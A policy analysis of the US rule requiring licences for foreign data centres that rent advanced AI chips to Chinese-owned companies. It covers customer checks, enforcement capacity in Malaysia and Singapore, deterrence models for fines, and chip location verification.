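The central provision, § 744.24, applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips. They need a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a state in "Country Group D:5". This group consists of states under an American arms embargo and had 22 members in January 2025, according to Perkins Coie. China is the obvious target, but the group also included Lebanon, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. BIS reviews applications case by case, so a licence is possible.

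The threshold is low, at roughly 760 H100s. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country about 66 times as much. It is less clear whether customers are counted separately or together, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". A data centre that rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese start-ups would exceed the threshold if they are counted together, but each start-up is far below it on its own. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider sending BIS comments on both the threshold and the counting method.

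Data centres that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data count as "linked", and their chips are added together. Large cloud companies often run their sites this way to move work to wherever there is spare capacity. One company's Chinese customers in Singapore and São Paulo could then count towards one total. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. This would make those customers easier to monitor, but could also keep each site below the threshold.

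The ownership checks extend further than the licence requirement, which applies only if a customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in a listed state. If a Chinese investor held 30 percent of a Singaporean company, the provider would record the stake, but the stake alone would not trigger the licence requirement. A Chinese start-up that really moved its headquarters and top holding company to Singapore might escape the requirement. The provider would have to judge whether the move was real, which it can seldom do from a registry extract.

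The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold a year after its chips arrived, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. The rule therefore works as a continuing KYC duty, because an operator has to know who its customers are for as long as it has the chips, including when a customer gets a new owner.

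Data centres that were already providing such services have until 17 February 2027, the end of a 90-day period, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Losing access to future chips may seem a distant threat to a provider with a hall full of new ones. Morrison Foerster also describes BIS's claims about the legality of older arrangements as "contestable". An operator that rented to Chinese companies before November could answer that it had relied on BIS's 2009 advice.

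The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption spares Chinese online retailers and social media companies with many users in Southeast Asia, but it is probably the hardest part of the rule to check. If a customer with 5,000 chips for recommending videos used some of them to train a language model at night, a provider without access to the customer's code would struggle to notice.

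### Licences for five countries

Under a second part of the rule, advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to change hands there, whoever the customers are. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold to these countries may end up with forbidden users. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

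This requirement applies regardless of what the exporter knows about the data centre's customers. That makes it useful where the government distrusts the customer checks, since an official in Washington examines each sale before the chips leave. It also burdens every local buyer, including a Malaysian company that serves only Malaysian hospitals.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excluded, provided that the exporter reports the transactions. A Microsoft data centre in Johor can therefore receive chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. BIS has some reason for the distinction, because American courts can reach Microsoft's managers, records and money in the United States. But qualifying for the exclusion is weak evidence that a company checks its customers well, and the exclusion gives American firms a commercial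 advantage. It also covers only the licence for the destination, so an American-owned data centre that serves Chinese companies above the threshold still comes under § 744.24.

BIS also warns governments that it will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export control system. It may also put the foreign companies and people involved on the Entity List, which bars them from receiving many American goods without a licence, or temporarily ban exports to them. "Tolerate" suggests that a government is unwilling to stop evasion, but officials in Washington could easily mistake a lack of staff for unwillingness.

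### When the customer hides its parent

The export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. The authorities can infer such awareness if a company deliberately ignored the facts or avoided learning them, so a provider that never asks who owns a large customer is poorly protected.

Suppose a new company in Singapore wants to rent 2,000 H100s in Johor, well above the threshold. It has two Singaporean directors, and its registered owner is a nominee for a group in Shenzhen. If the company pays from a Singaporean bank, describes a believable project and connects from Singaporean addresses, the provider may check everything properly and still have no "knowledge". If the invoices go to Shenzhen and the engineers log in from there, a provider that continues without asking questions has probably disregarded a warning.

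The standard thus works much better against careless providers than against skilled customers. A better disguise also makes it harder to prove that the provider knew. The evidence is in the provider's emails, contracts and logs, which are in the host state, and a prosecutor in Washington may need that state's help to get them.

Commercial databases help with owners who are easy to find. The Affiliates Rule, a separate BIS rule that extends restrictions on listed companies to firms they own, has already shown the databases' limits. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Long Awaited Affiliates Rule* warns that screening lists may miss some of these firms, especially as certain jurisdictions try to obscure the ownership data behind the lists. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) adds that European data protection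 law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may forbid a company to obtain the information, so a provider could break one country's law by requesting information that another country requires.

A stricter standard would hold the provider responsible even if the customer had deceived it. Providers would check customers more carefully, but they would have reason to refuse any customer whose ownership was difficult to trace. Many honest companies in countries with poor company registries would lose access. The knowledge standard is easier to defend as fair, though it leaves investigators to find the customers who hide their identity best.

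BIS can also put providers on notice by publishing a company's name. In November 2026 it added seven companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, including the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix. Providers can no longer plausibly claim to be unaware of the suspicions about these companies. But the owners of a listed company can register another under a new name, so providers still have to check who owns their customers.

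### What the United States can do alone

The United States can stop a shipment from an American company without foreign permission. It can refuse export licences, put a data centre on the Entity List, and penalise exporters or parent companies with assets in America. Data centres must replace their chips every few years to stay competitive, so losing access to American chips would hurt even one that is already full, unless its operator expects to buy Chinese chips.

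However, American officials cannot inspect the data centre or compel a local employee to testify without the host state's help. They can watch for large purchases and get information from informants or banks. The licence application may also be informative, but the applicant wrote it, and checking whether the data centre serves the customers it names mostly requires someone on site.

Malaysia's response in November 2026 shows how far American pressure can go. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. He said he "cannot see what law" would apply if the company had bought chips for its own use in data centres. The United States released its new rule a few days later. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)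 reports that by 18 November Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, and that Johari told data centre operators that day to comply with the rule. He wanted evidence of any illegal re-export, including shipping documents, before he would accuse anyone.

The next week the Malaysian Investment Development Authority prepared a notice advising every data centre operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed companies. Tan (2026) also reports, in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, that the trade ministry checked the names against the authority's records and found that one of the seven, an Indonesian company, did not operate in Malaysia, which would have been hard to establish from Washington. Malaysia had acted on a foreign blacklist within days and without a new law. A scandal over Megaspeed's dealings with Nvidia had added to the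 pressure, so the rule may not fully explain the response.

Malaysia had strong commercial reasons to cooperate. It attracted RM123.5 billion in data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*), and much of that is worth little without American chips. But this investment also gives the government a reason not to look too closely at paying customers. American pressure probably works best on visible acts, such as circulating a blacklist, and less well on routine checks that officials in Washington cannot see.

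### The argument over extraterritorial reach

The American government's main argument for controlling remote use of advanced chips is consistency. A Chinese company already needed a licence to have these chips shipped to it, even outside China, and BIS calls the control on remote use a "logical extension" of that rule. Rented chips can train the same models as purchased ones, and BIS fears that such models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. BIS also says it wants American technology to spread for legitimate commercial purposes, which a complete ban on foreign data centres would prevent.

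The dispute over whether US rules can follow American technology abroad is much older than cloud computing. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, partly because they had used American technology to make it. The European Community protested that neither the location of goods nor the origin of technology gave the United States authority over companies in Europe. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November, after months of conflict with his allies. Companies worldwide now apply US export rules to goods they want to keep buying, but many governments still dispute that the United States has this authority.

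Defenders of the rule can reply that nobody has to buy American chips, and that a buyer accepts the conditions that come with them. This is reasonable for chips a data centre orders after November 2026. It is less convincing for chips bought earlier, when BIS's published position was that renting them out needed no licence. Those owners accepted different conditions, and the United States changed them afterwards. The objection is strongest against the 90-day deadline. Third parties that bought used chips never made even the original agreement.

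Host states have objected mainly to the rule's effect on their own relations with China. On 1 December Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that he would accept American conditions on American companies' investments but would not let them bind investors from China or elsewhere. His remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) were about chips manufactured in Malaysia, so his position on rented chips is less certain. If he applied the same distinction to data centres, it would conflict with § 744.24, which applies to American chips in both Chinese-owned and Malaysian-owned buildings.

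Singapore has been more accommodating. Its government does "not condone" companies that use their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Singapore and the United States agreed to keep communicating about the current investigations (AsiaOne, 2026, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*) and to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology (CNA, 2026, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*). These statements leave open whether Singapore would punish a company that broke only an American rule.

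EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures against the rule. Since 2021, China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law has allowed Chinese companies to sue, in Chinese courts, anyone who carries out foreign measures that discriminate against them. A data centre that turns away a Shenzhen customer to satisfy BIS could face such a claim if it also has business in China.

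Industry has also complained, mainly about uncertainty. BIS put the rule into force without first asking for comments, which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 permits (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after they had to start complying. Malaysia's trade minister was also still seeking clarification from Washington about services to third parties, and a host state will struggle to supervise a foreign rule it does not fully understand.

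The security case for closing the rental route is strong, but the rule is harder to justify as a way of governing what happens in other countries. Under it, the United States expects foreign data centres to investigate their customers on its behalf and offers their governments little in return.

### Duties that a state imposes at home

India regulated providers more directly. In April 2022 CERT-In, the national agency for cybersecurity incidents, issued directions to data centres, cloud companies, and sellers of virtual servers and of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Providers had to record each customer's validated name, address and telephone number, the dates and purpose of the hire, the internet addresses assigned to the customer, and the customer's "ownership pattern". They had to keep these records for at least five years after the customer left. They also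 had to report security incidents within six hours and keep system logs for 180 days.

The directions cover much of what Egan and Heim proposed, but they apply to every customer. They set no threshold for computing power and do not require providers to report customers who use a great deal of it. The agency can demand the records when it investigates an incident. This helps a state find the person behind a hacked server, but it would not reveal a large training run unless someone already had a reason to ask.

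Several VPN companies removed their servers from India in response, beginning with ExpressVPN in June 2022, followed by Surfshark and NordVPN. ExpressVPN continued to offer Indian internet addresses through machines in Singapore and Britain. International trade associations objected to the costs and the six-hour deadline. CERT-In gave smaller companies until late September to comply and also extended the deadline for validating customers' details. The large cloud companies kept their Indian data centres.

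A VPN company sells privacy and can move a few rented servers in an afternoon, so it had a reason to leave and an easy way to do so. A company that has spent billions on a data centre for AI chips cannot move the building, though it can build the next one elsewhere. A domestic duty on compute providers would therefore bind existing data centres fairly well but might drive away new ones. India also claimed authority over foreign providers that served Indian users, but it had no supply of chips to withhold from those that ignored it.

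China's law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, similarly requires companies that provide server hosting or cloud services to obtain their users' real identities. The Chinese authorities have ample power to enforce this at home, but the law is meant to trace fraudsters, and it gives the United States no right to see the records.

The European Union has no general know-your-customer duty for cloud providers. Its Digital Services Act makes online marketplaces verify the traders who sell through them, and its AI Act regulates developers of large models. Since August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has allowed prosecutors in one member state to order a service provider in another to hand over customer data in criminal cases. This solves part of the cross-border problem within the Union, but it covers only data the provider already has, so if a customer registered under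 a false name, prosecutors will receive that name.

In the Gulf, the main customer checks on advanced chips come from American licence conditions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. Saudi Arabia's communications regulator had published a draft law in April 2025 that would let some data centres in the kingdom operate under the law of another state. If that state had strict KYC rules and could enforce them in Saudi Arabia, a customer would gain little by choosing a data centre there.

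Malaysia introduced controls on the movement of American AI chips in 2025 and may soon add its own disclosure duty. Johari's proposed law would let the government monitor data centres and their use of these chips. Companies planning a data centre would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of chips they are bringing in. Malaysian officials could then notice if chips disappeared from a building, but they would also need the customers' names and owners to find out who was using the chips remotely.

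## Supervision when the regulator has few staff

On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the new American chip rules because they did not know who was importing the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he had asked Washington for a list. Malaysia has a well-developed civil service and only 117 approved data centre projects, yet its customs officers and regulators did not have complete records of Nvidia's customers in the country. Many other states that hope to attract data centres have smaller agencies and less experience.

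### What a supervisor does

A supervisor licenses providers, inspects them, investigates suspected violations and penalises those it can prove.

| Task | Staff and skills | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|
| License | A few lawyers and accountants who can trace a company's owners | To refuse a licence, attach conditions to it and withdraw it |
| Inspect | Examiners who know company records, engineers who can read a cluster's logs | To enter the building and see customer files and logs |
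| Investigate | Detectives, forensic accountants, contacts in other states | To search, seize documents, question staff and request evidence from abroad |
| Penalise | Lawyers who can defend a decision on appeal | To fine in proportion to the gain, close a business or refer it for prosecution |

Licensing requires the least staff time. A large data centre usually needs official permission for its land and electricity anyway, so the state can withhold that permission until it knows who owns the company.

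Inspection takes more people, though not an impossible number. Suppose a team of three inspectors needs two weeks for each data centre, including preparation and writing up the findings. In 46 working weeks the team could inspect 23 sites, so it would need about five years to visit all 117 Malaysian projects. Five teams, or fifteen people, could visit almost all of them every year. Keeping those people may be harder than paying for the posts, because an engineer who can read a cluster's logs can probably earn more working for a data centre.

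Small agencies are weakest at investigation, since the customer's bank account, parent company and engineers may each be in a different country. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI. They found that most had made good progress in setting up institutions but were weaker in verification, compliance and accountability. Their study did not cover compute providers specifically, but it suggests that states find it easier to create an agency than to make it effective.

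### How large a fine has to be

A simple model shows how inspection and punishment work together. A provider that cares only about money will obey a rule if breaking it costs more, on average, than it earns:

detection probability × penalty > gain from the violation

Suppose a provider rents 1,000 chips for a year to a customer it should have refused, at $2 per chip-hour, a price near the lower end of the range for H100s in 2025. Its revenue is:

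1,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $17.5 million

At a profit margin of 30 percent, the gain from the violation is about $5.3 million. To deter it, the fine must exceed $105 million if the regulator has a 5 percent chance of detecting the violation, but only $10.5 million if the chance is 50 percent.

The probability of detecting a violation is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the chance that the inspection reveals the violation. A team that inspects one data centre in five each year and identifies one disguised customer in four detects 5 percent of violations. Even if the team inspected every data centre each year, it would have to identify half of the disguised customers to detect 50 percent. More inspections therefore achieve little if the inspectors cannot recognise a nominee owner.

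The required fine depends heavily on rental prices. In the example, each chip-hour costs the provider $1.40 and earns it a profit of 60 cents. If the rental price rose to $3 and costs stayed the same, the profit would rise to $1.60, and at 5 percent detection the fine would have to exceed $280 million. A fine that a legislature sets when rental prices are low can therefore be far too small once they rise.

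The example also assumes that the chips would otherwise stand idle. If a lawful customer would have paid $1.90 an hour, the provider gains only 10 cents per chip-hour from the violation, or $876,000 a year, and a fine of about $17.5 million would deter the violation even if the chance of detection were only 5 percent. Providers are therefore easier to supervise when lawful customers are waiting. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that data centre companies in Malaysia told a local banker that demand still exceeded supply, but that industry sources estimated that about half of the country's capacity served the Chinese market. A single provider could replace its Chinese customers more easily than the whole industry could.

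Actual penalties may be too low. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* puts the maximum American administrative fine at twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation. If the year's rent in the example counted as the transaction, the maximum would be $35 million, which would deter only if the chance of detection were above 15 percent. David Peters, BIS's head of enforcement, considers the fines too small to deter violators and wants Congress to consider raising them.

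Long record-keeping periods improve detection without more inspections. If inspectors choose one data centre in five at random each year and look only at current customers, they have a 20 percent chance of visiting during a one-year violation. If providers must keep their records for five years, inspectors have five chances to find it, and the probability that they visit at least once rises to 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67 percent. The penalty for missing records has to be as high as the penalty for the violation, or a guilty provider will delete its records.

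Rewards for informants also help, because employees often know what an inspector would take months to discover. Egan and Heim mention a US law of December 2022 that increased rewards for reporting money laundering. An informant who received 10 percent of a $10.5 million fine would get $1.05 million, which the regulator could pay out of the fine.

### Providers with little to lose

A fine deters only a provider that can pay it. A small provider may rent its building, borrow against its chips and send its profits to a parent company abroad. If it has only $2 million of its own, a court that fines it $105 million can collect only $2 million. Since this is less than the $5.3 million gain, the fine would not deter the provider even if detection were certain.

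The regulator can require the provider to post a bond, either as a deposit or as a bank guarantee, which it loses if it is caught breaking the rules. If the regulator detects 50 percent of violations, a bond of $10.5 million would be enough to deter them. At 5 percent, the bond would have to be $105 million, six times the year's revenue from the chips, and only very large companies could raise that much. A bond ensures that there is money to pay the penalty, but the state still needs inspectors to detect violations.

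Withdrawing the licence costs the provider its future profits. If it expects to earn $10 million a year from lawful business over the next five years, it risks losing $50 million, and the threat deters this violation if the chance of detection is above about 10.5 percent. An owner who plans to close the company after one lucrative contract has no future profits to lose. The regulator also has to refuse that owner's next application, which requires knowing who the owner is.

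Losing access to new chips has a similar effect, but another state usually makes the decision. It hurts a growing company most, and lenders and shareholders may react before any regulator does. A Malaysian investment banker told Teoh that once the United States opens an investigation into a company, "no lender will touch you". In the week of 10 November 2026, YTL Power, a Malaysian company with a data centre business, lost an eighth of its market value, or about $1.3 billion, as investors worried that it depended on the now blacklisted cloud company Megaspeed. That loss is far larger than any fine in the example, but investors and lenders can punish a company on suspicion alone, and their reaction hardly affects a private company with no loans.

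The threat of prison can deter managers even if their company has no assets. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and each faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted. But a court needs the defendant in custody, so the threat is weak against a manager who stays in a state that refuses extradition.

### American banks before and after 1985

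The Bank Secrecy Act, which regulators left largely unenforced until 1985, shows how quickly behaviour can change when enforcement becomes credible. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (1986), a study by Congress's audit office, the Treasury fined only seven institutions between 1970 and 1985, for a total of about $800,000. It left most of the work to three of its own bureaus and five outside agencies, some of which sent it no regular reports. A senior official admitted in 1980 that bank examiners had missed serious violations at a number of banks.

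The decisive case began in 1982, when the Treasury compared two sets of figures and noticed that the Federal Reserve's bank in Massachusetts held much more cash than local banks had reported (Los Angeles Times 1985). This led to a criminal investigation, and in February 1985 the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.2 billion in currency transactions with foreign banks. It paid the maximum fine of $500,000.

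Other banks reacted at once. Shawmut Bank began an internal review on the day of the guilty plea and then admitted that it had failed to report $191.2 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Bank in Boston Admits Currency Error*. Reports to the government rose from 68,000 in January 1985 to 127,000 in April and 255,000 in December. During the year the Treasury opened reviews of 76 institutions, most of which had come forward, and fined eleven of them a total of $5.1 million. Fines also grew, from the $2.25 million that Crocker National Bank paid that August to the $4.75 million that Bank of America paid later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B of A Fined $4.75 Million for Not Reporting Cash Dealings*.

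Banks probably responded this way because they thought the government was now more likely to catch them and because they feared the publicity. The size of the first fine can hardly explain the response, since $500,000 was about 0.04 percent of the unreported money. Treasury and tax officials believed that enforcement had directly caused the rise, but GAO did not test this.

The government was not ready for so many reports. Its processing centre in Detroit could handle about 60,000 a month, and the backlog grew from 196,000 in January 1985 to 1.3 million in March 1986. By then, investigators could not search any report that had arrived after October. Temporary staff helped clear the backlog by late May. The new Treasury office in charge of the Act had four professional posts, two of them vacant in June 1986.

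A small regulator of compute providers could learn from how the Treasury found the Massachusetts violations. Comparing the chips a manufacturer has sold with the chips providers declare takes few staff and would show where to look first. The list of importers that the Malaysian minister requested would make this comparison possible. One well-publicised case might then persuade other providers to correct their files.

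### American checks abroad

BIS sends export control officers to other countries to check what has happened to American goods. It had 12 abroad in June 2025, according to Axios (2025), and 25 by July 2026. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), who heads the bureau, asked Congress for money to station 65 abroad and to expand the whole enforcement unit from 299 to 669 positions. He said his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle.

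These officers check many kinds of goods besides chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* reports 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Officers posted abroad made 88 percent of them, or about 135 each if there were 12 officers. Only 54 checks took place before shipment, although the bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025. Most checks therefore took place after the goods had shipped, when the United States could no longer simply withhold them.

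In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or 0.0097 percent, for a check after shipment, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The probability of detection in the model differs from this rate because BIS concentrates on high-risk shipments and also acts on other information. At this rate, though, an ordinary exporter has little reason to expect a visit.

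The auditors also found that BIS had lost track of some checks it had already approved. Of the 642 checks it selected over five years, 99 were still open in its tracking system. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, BIS had failed to add the Chinese companies to its watch list. Managers learned of the problem from the audit, partly because the software could not alert them to overdue cases. Sending more officers abroad would not fix this, because the delays arose among staff who were supposed to review the results.

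Some states might ask trade officials or embassy staff to do inspections alongside their regular work. BIS has used staff of the International Trade Administration, an agency that promotes American exports, for some of its checks. In a study of firearms exports, GAO warned that without guidance BIS could not be sure these staff were qualified and impartial. A host state that gave data centre inspections to its investment agency would have the same conflict of interest.

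With few inspectors, the United States has relied on large penalties. Kessler reported that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and in February 2026 the chip equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million. By Peters's account, the enforcement unit brought in $192 million in penalties in fiscal year 2025, more than twice its $87 million budget. This approach works on companies that have large assets and plan to keep doing business in the American market. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, points out that chip smugglers often use shell companies and intermediaries in places with limited enforcement capacity, where such a fine would be hard to collect.

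### What Malaysia and Singapore have done

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and at least 30 days' notice to the government for sending American AI chips out of the country. The rule gives customs officers a clear legal basis for stopping a shipment, but it does not cover foreign customers who use the chips over the internet, and data centres need not disclose their end users. Officials can count the chips that leave with a permit, but they do not know how many should remain in the country because Malaysia requires no licence to import them.

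In November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry began checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips illegally. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reported that enforcement agencies would help. Officials had already visited data centres where Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was a tenant. The ministry described these as regular monitoring and denied that the visits had cleared the company. Malaysia evidently has officials who can enter a data centre, but without a law on end users they have no customer records to demand.

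Malaysia's government could collect importers' names by introducing an import licence, which would take time but would not require American help. Getting the names from the United States would be quicker and could cover chips already in the country. The United States may hesitate to provide them, because its law generally treats information in export licence applications as confidential unless the US government decides that disclosure is in the national interest. Malaysia's difficulties are due partly to a lack of capacity and partly to its choice to leave imports unlicensed while investment was growing.

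Singapore has gone further and prosecuted people. In February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three of them with fraud. The three allegedly misled suppliers about who would finally receive servers worth about $390 million that went from Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore could bring this case without enforcing an American export rule because deceiving a supplier is a crime under its own law. Many other states could do the same without new legislation. But fraud law is of little use if the supplier knew who would really receive the servers.

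Singapore also had trouble getting evidence. Its authorities said in November 2026 that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed. Malaysia made a similar complaint three weeks later. The United States wants both governments to enforce its controls, and sharing what it knows would probably cost it less than sending more of its own officers.

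### Conditions attached to the chips

If the host state cannot supervise a provider, the exporting state can set conditions before the chips arrive. Under the American system of validated end users, a foreign company approved by BIS can receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS opened the system to data centres in 2024. Applicants must describe their customers, security and networks, and allow American officials to visit.

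The applicant pays for most of this, which makes the system attractive to a small host state. Approval is also valuable to the company, and BIS can take it away. In September 2025 it revoked the approvals that had let foreign-owned chip factories in China receive American equipment without individual licences. But someone still has to check that approved operators keep their promises, and BIS has few officers to visit their data centres, so the system can work for a few dozen large operators but not for hundreds of small ones.

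The agreements with Gulf states work the same way on a larger scale. The November 2025 approvals let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both companies want many more, so the United States can make each new delivery depend on how they used the last. This is a stronger incentive than a one-off fine, and it requires no local court. However, the companies have close ties to their governments, which are American military partners, so the United States may hesitate to stop deliveries over a violation that it would punish severely in a private company.

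Chip sellers can add their own conditions. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit their Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, according to Teoh. These conditions cost governments nothing, but the 49 percent limit is much looser than the American rule of November 2026. A provider with 10,000 H100s could rent about 4,900 to Chinese companies within Nvidia's limit, more than six times the number that triggers a licence requirement. Nvidia also earns money from every chip it sells, so it has a reason not to investigate a good customer too closely. *Nvidia clamps down on export rules* (Prickett, 2026) reports that the company set up a board committee to oversee export controls only in November 2026, after questions about its chief executive's relationship with an alleged Chinese spy.

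### Supervision from the home state

A large provider's home state can examine the company's customer checks at headquarters, including those for data centres abroad. Banking already works partly this way. The FATF expects a bank to apply its home state's rules in foreign branches where the host's rules are weaker, as far as local law allows. If local law forbids it, the bank must tell its home supervisor.

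Supervising compute providers this way would be fairly cheap, because one team could review customer files from many countries on the same computer system. The approach has the same limits as reporting to the home state: inspectors cannot enter the building without the host state's permission, local privacy law may block the transfer of files, and providers that operate only locally are not covered.

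Home-state supervision of an international company can fail if no state is clearly its home. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had a holding company in Luxembourg, its main subsidiaries in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and much of its management in London. No supervisor oversaw the whole group, and regulators in several countries closed it in July 1991 after discovering massive fraud. The following year the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, agreed that a capable home authority should supervise every international bank as a whole, and that host states could restrict or refuse a bank that lacked such a supervisor. Host states could apply the same test to a cloud company that is registered in Singapore, keeps its chips in Johor and has its real owner somewhere else.

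### Shared supervisors and technical help

Several small states can also share one supervisor. The banking commission of the West African Monetary Union, founded in 1990, supervises banks in eight countries, most of which would struggle to maintain a full team of specialists alone. The European Union's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority plans to have more than 400 staff for all its work, which will include direct supervision of 40 high-risk financial groups from 2028. A shared supervisor for computing could start much smaller. In Southeast Asia, fifteen or twenty inspectors might cover the largest data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia, and a provider could no longer avoid inspection by moving from Johor to the nearby Indonesian island of Batam.

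The obstacle is political, because each government would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres and accept decisions that might drive away an investor. Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne, and its neighbours are competing for the same projects. The states that gain the most from weak rules have the least reason to join, and providers could move to any state that stayed out. A chip-exporting state could encourage others to join by offering members faster licences.

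Technical assistance requires less of the host state. A foreign government or international organisation trains inspectors, provides software or lends an expert for a year. The US State Department has long run such a programme for customs and export control officials. Training costs little compared with a data centre, but its effects can disappear when the trained staff leave for better-paid jobs. Assistance works best when the host has already created permanent posts and given inspectors the right to see customer records. Better training will change little if the government prefers not to know who the customers are.

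### Chips that report their location

An exporting state could reduce its need for inspectors if the chips themselves provided evidence of where they were. The usual method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so:

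maximum distance ≈ 100 km × response time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's response within 10 milliseconds, the chip is probably within about 1,000 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away and would need at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip appear further away, which causes false alarms, but no network trick can make it appear much closer. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it in a device near the server. The smuggler could also disconnect the chip, and an inspector would then have to find out why it had stopped responding.

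Part of the technology for locating chips already exists. In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that data centre operators could install to monitor their chips, including their location. Honest operators can use it to prove compliance, but smugglers will not install it. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips that need an export licence. This would take effect 180 days after the bill became law, and exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with.

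The manufacturer would bear most of the cost, since it would have to run the servers and follow up on missing answers. A state like Malaysia could then get a regular list of chips that had disappeared from their declared buildings, which a few customs officers could investigate. But a location check does not show who is using a chip. If a company in Shenzhen rents 5,000 chips in Johor, the check will correctly place all of them in Johor.

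Chips that measured their own use would come closer to solving this problem, but they would take longer to arrive. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for its operations, but that Nvidia designed them for finding faults and an operator may be able to manipulate them. He cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Even with a reliable meter, someone would still have to identify the customer by checking the contract and finding out who owns the company that signed it.

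## Evasion through permissive jurisdictions

A Chinese AI company that trained its models in a Malaysian data centre rented the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore clamped down on exports of AI technology, the Malaysian data centre company asked its client to register in Malaysia instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation. The customer and the work stayed the same, but a company registered in Malaysia now signed the contract, so Singapore's officials had less reason to ask about it.

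When one place becomes stricter and some of the conduct moves elsewhere instead of stopping, criminologists call it displacement. A KYC duty can lead customers to rent compute in another country and providers to build there. How many move depends on what they gain and how difficult and expensive it is to move.

### What it costs to move

A customer that cares only about money will move if:

gain from avoiding the check > set-up cost + extra price per chip-hour × chip-hours

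Suppose renting chips in a permissive state costs 20 percent more than the usual $2 an hour. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 48,000 H100s about 60 days, or 69 million chip-hours, so the customer would pay nearly $28 million extra. No company would pay that to avoid know-your-customer paperwork, but one that expects every strict provider to refuse it may well pay, because its alternative is having no model at all. The strict state therefore loses little honest business, but the customers who leave are the ones the checks were meant to catch.

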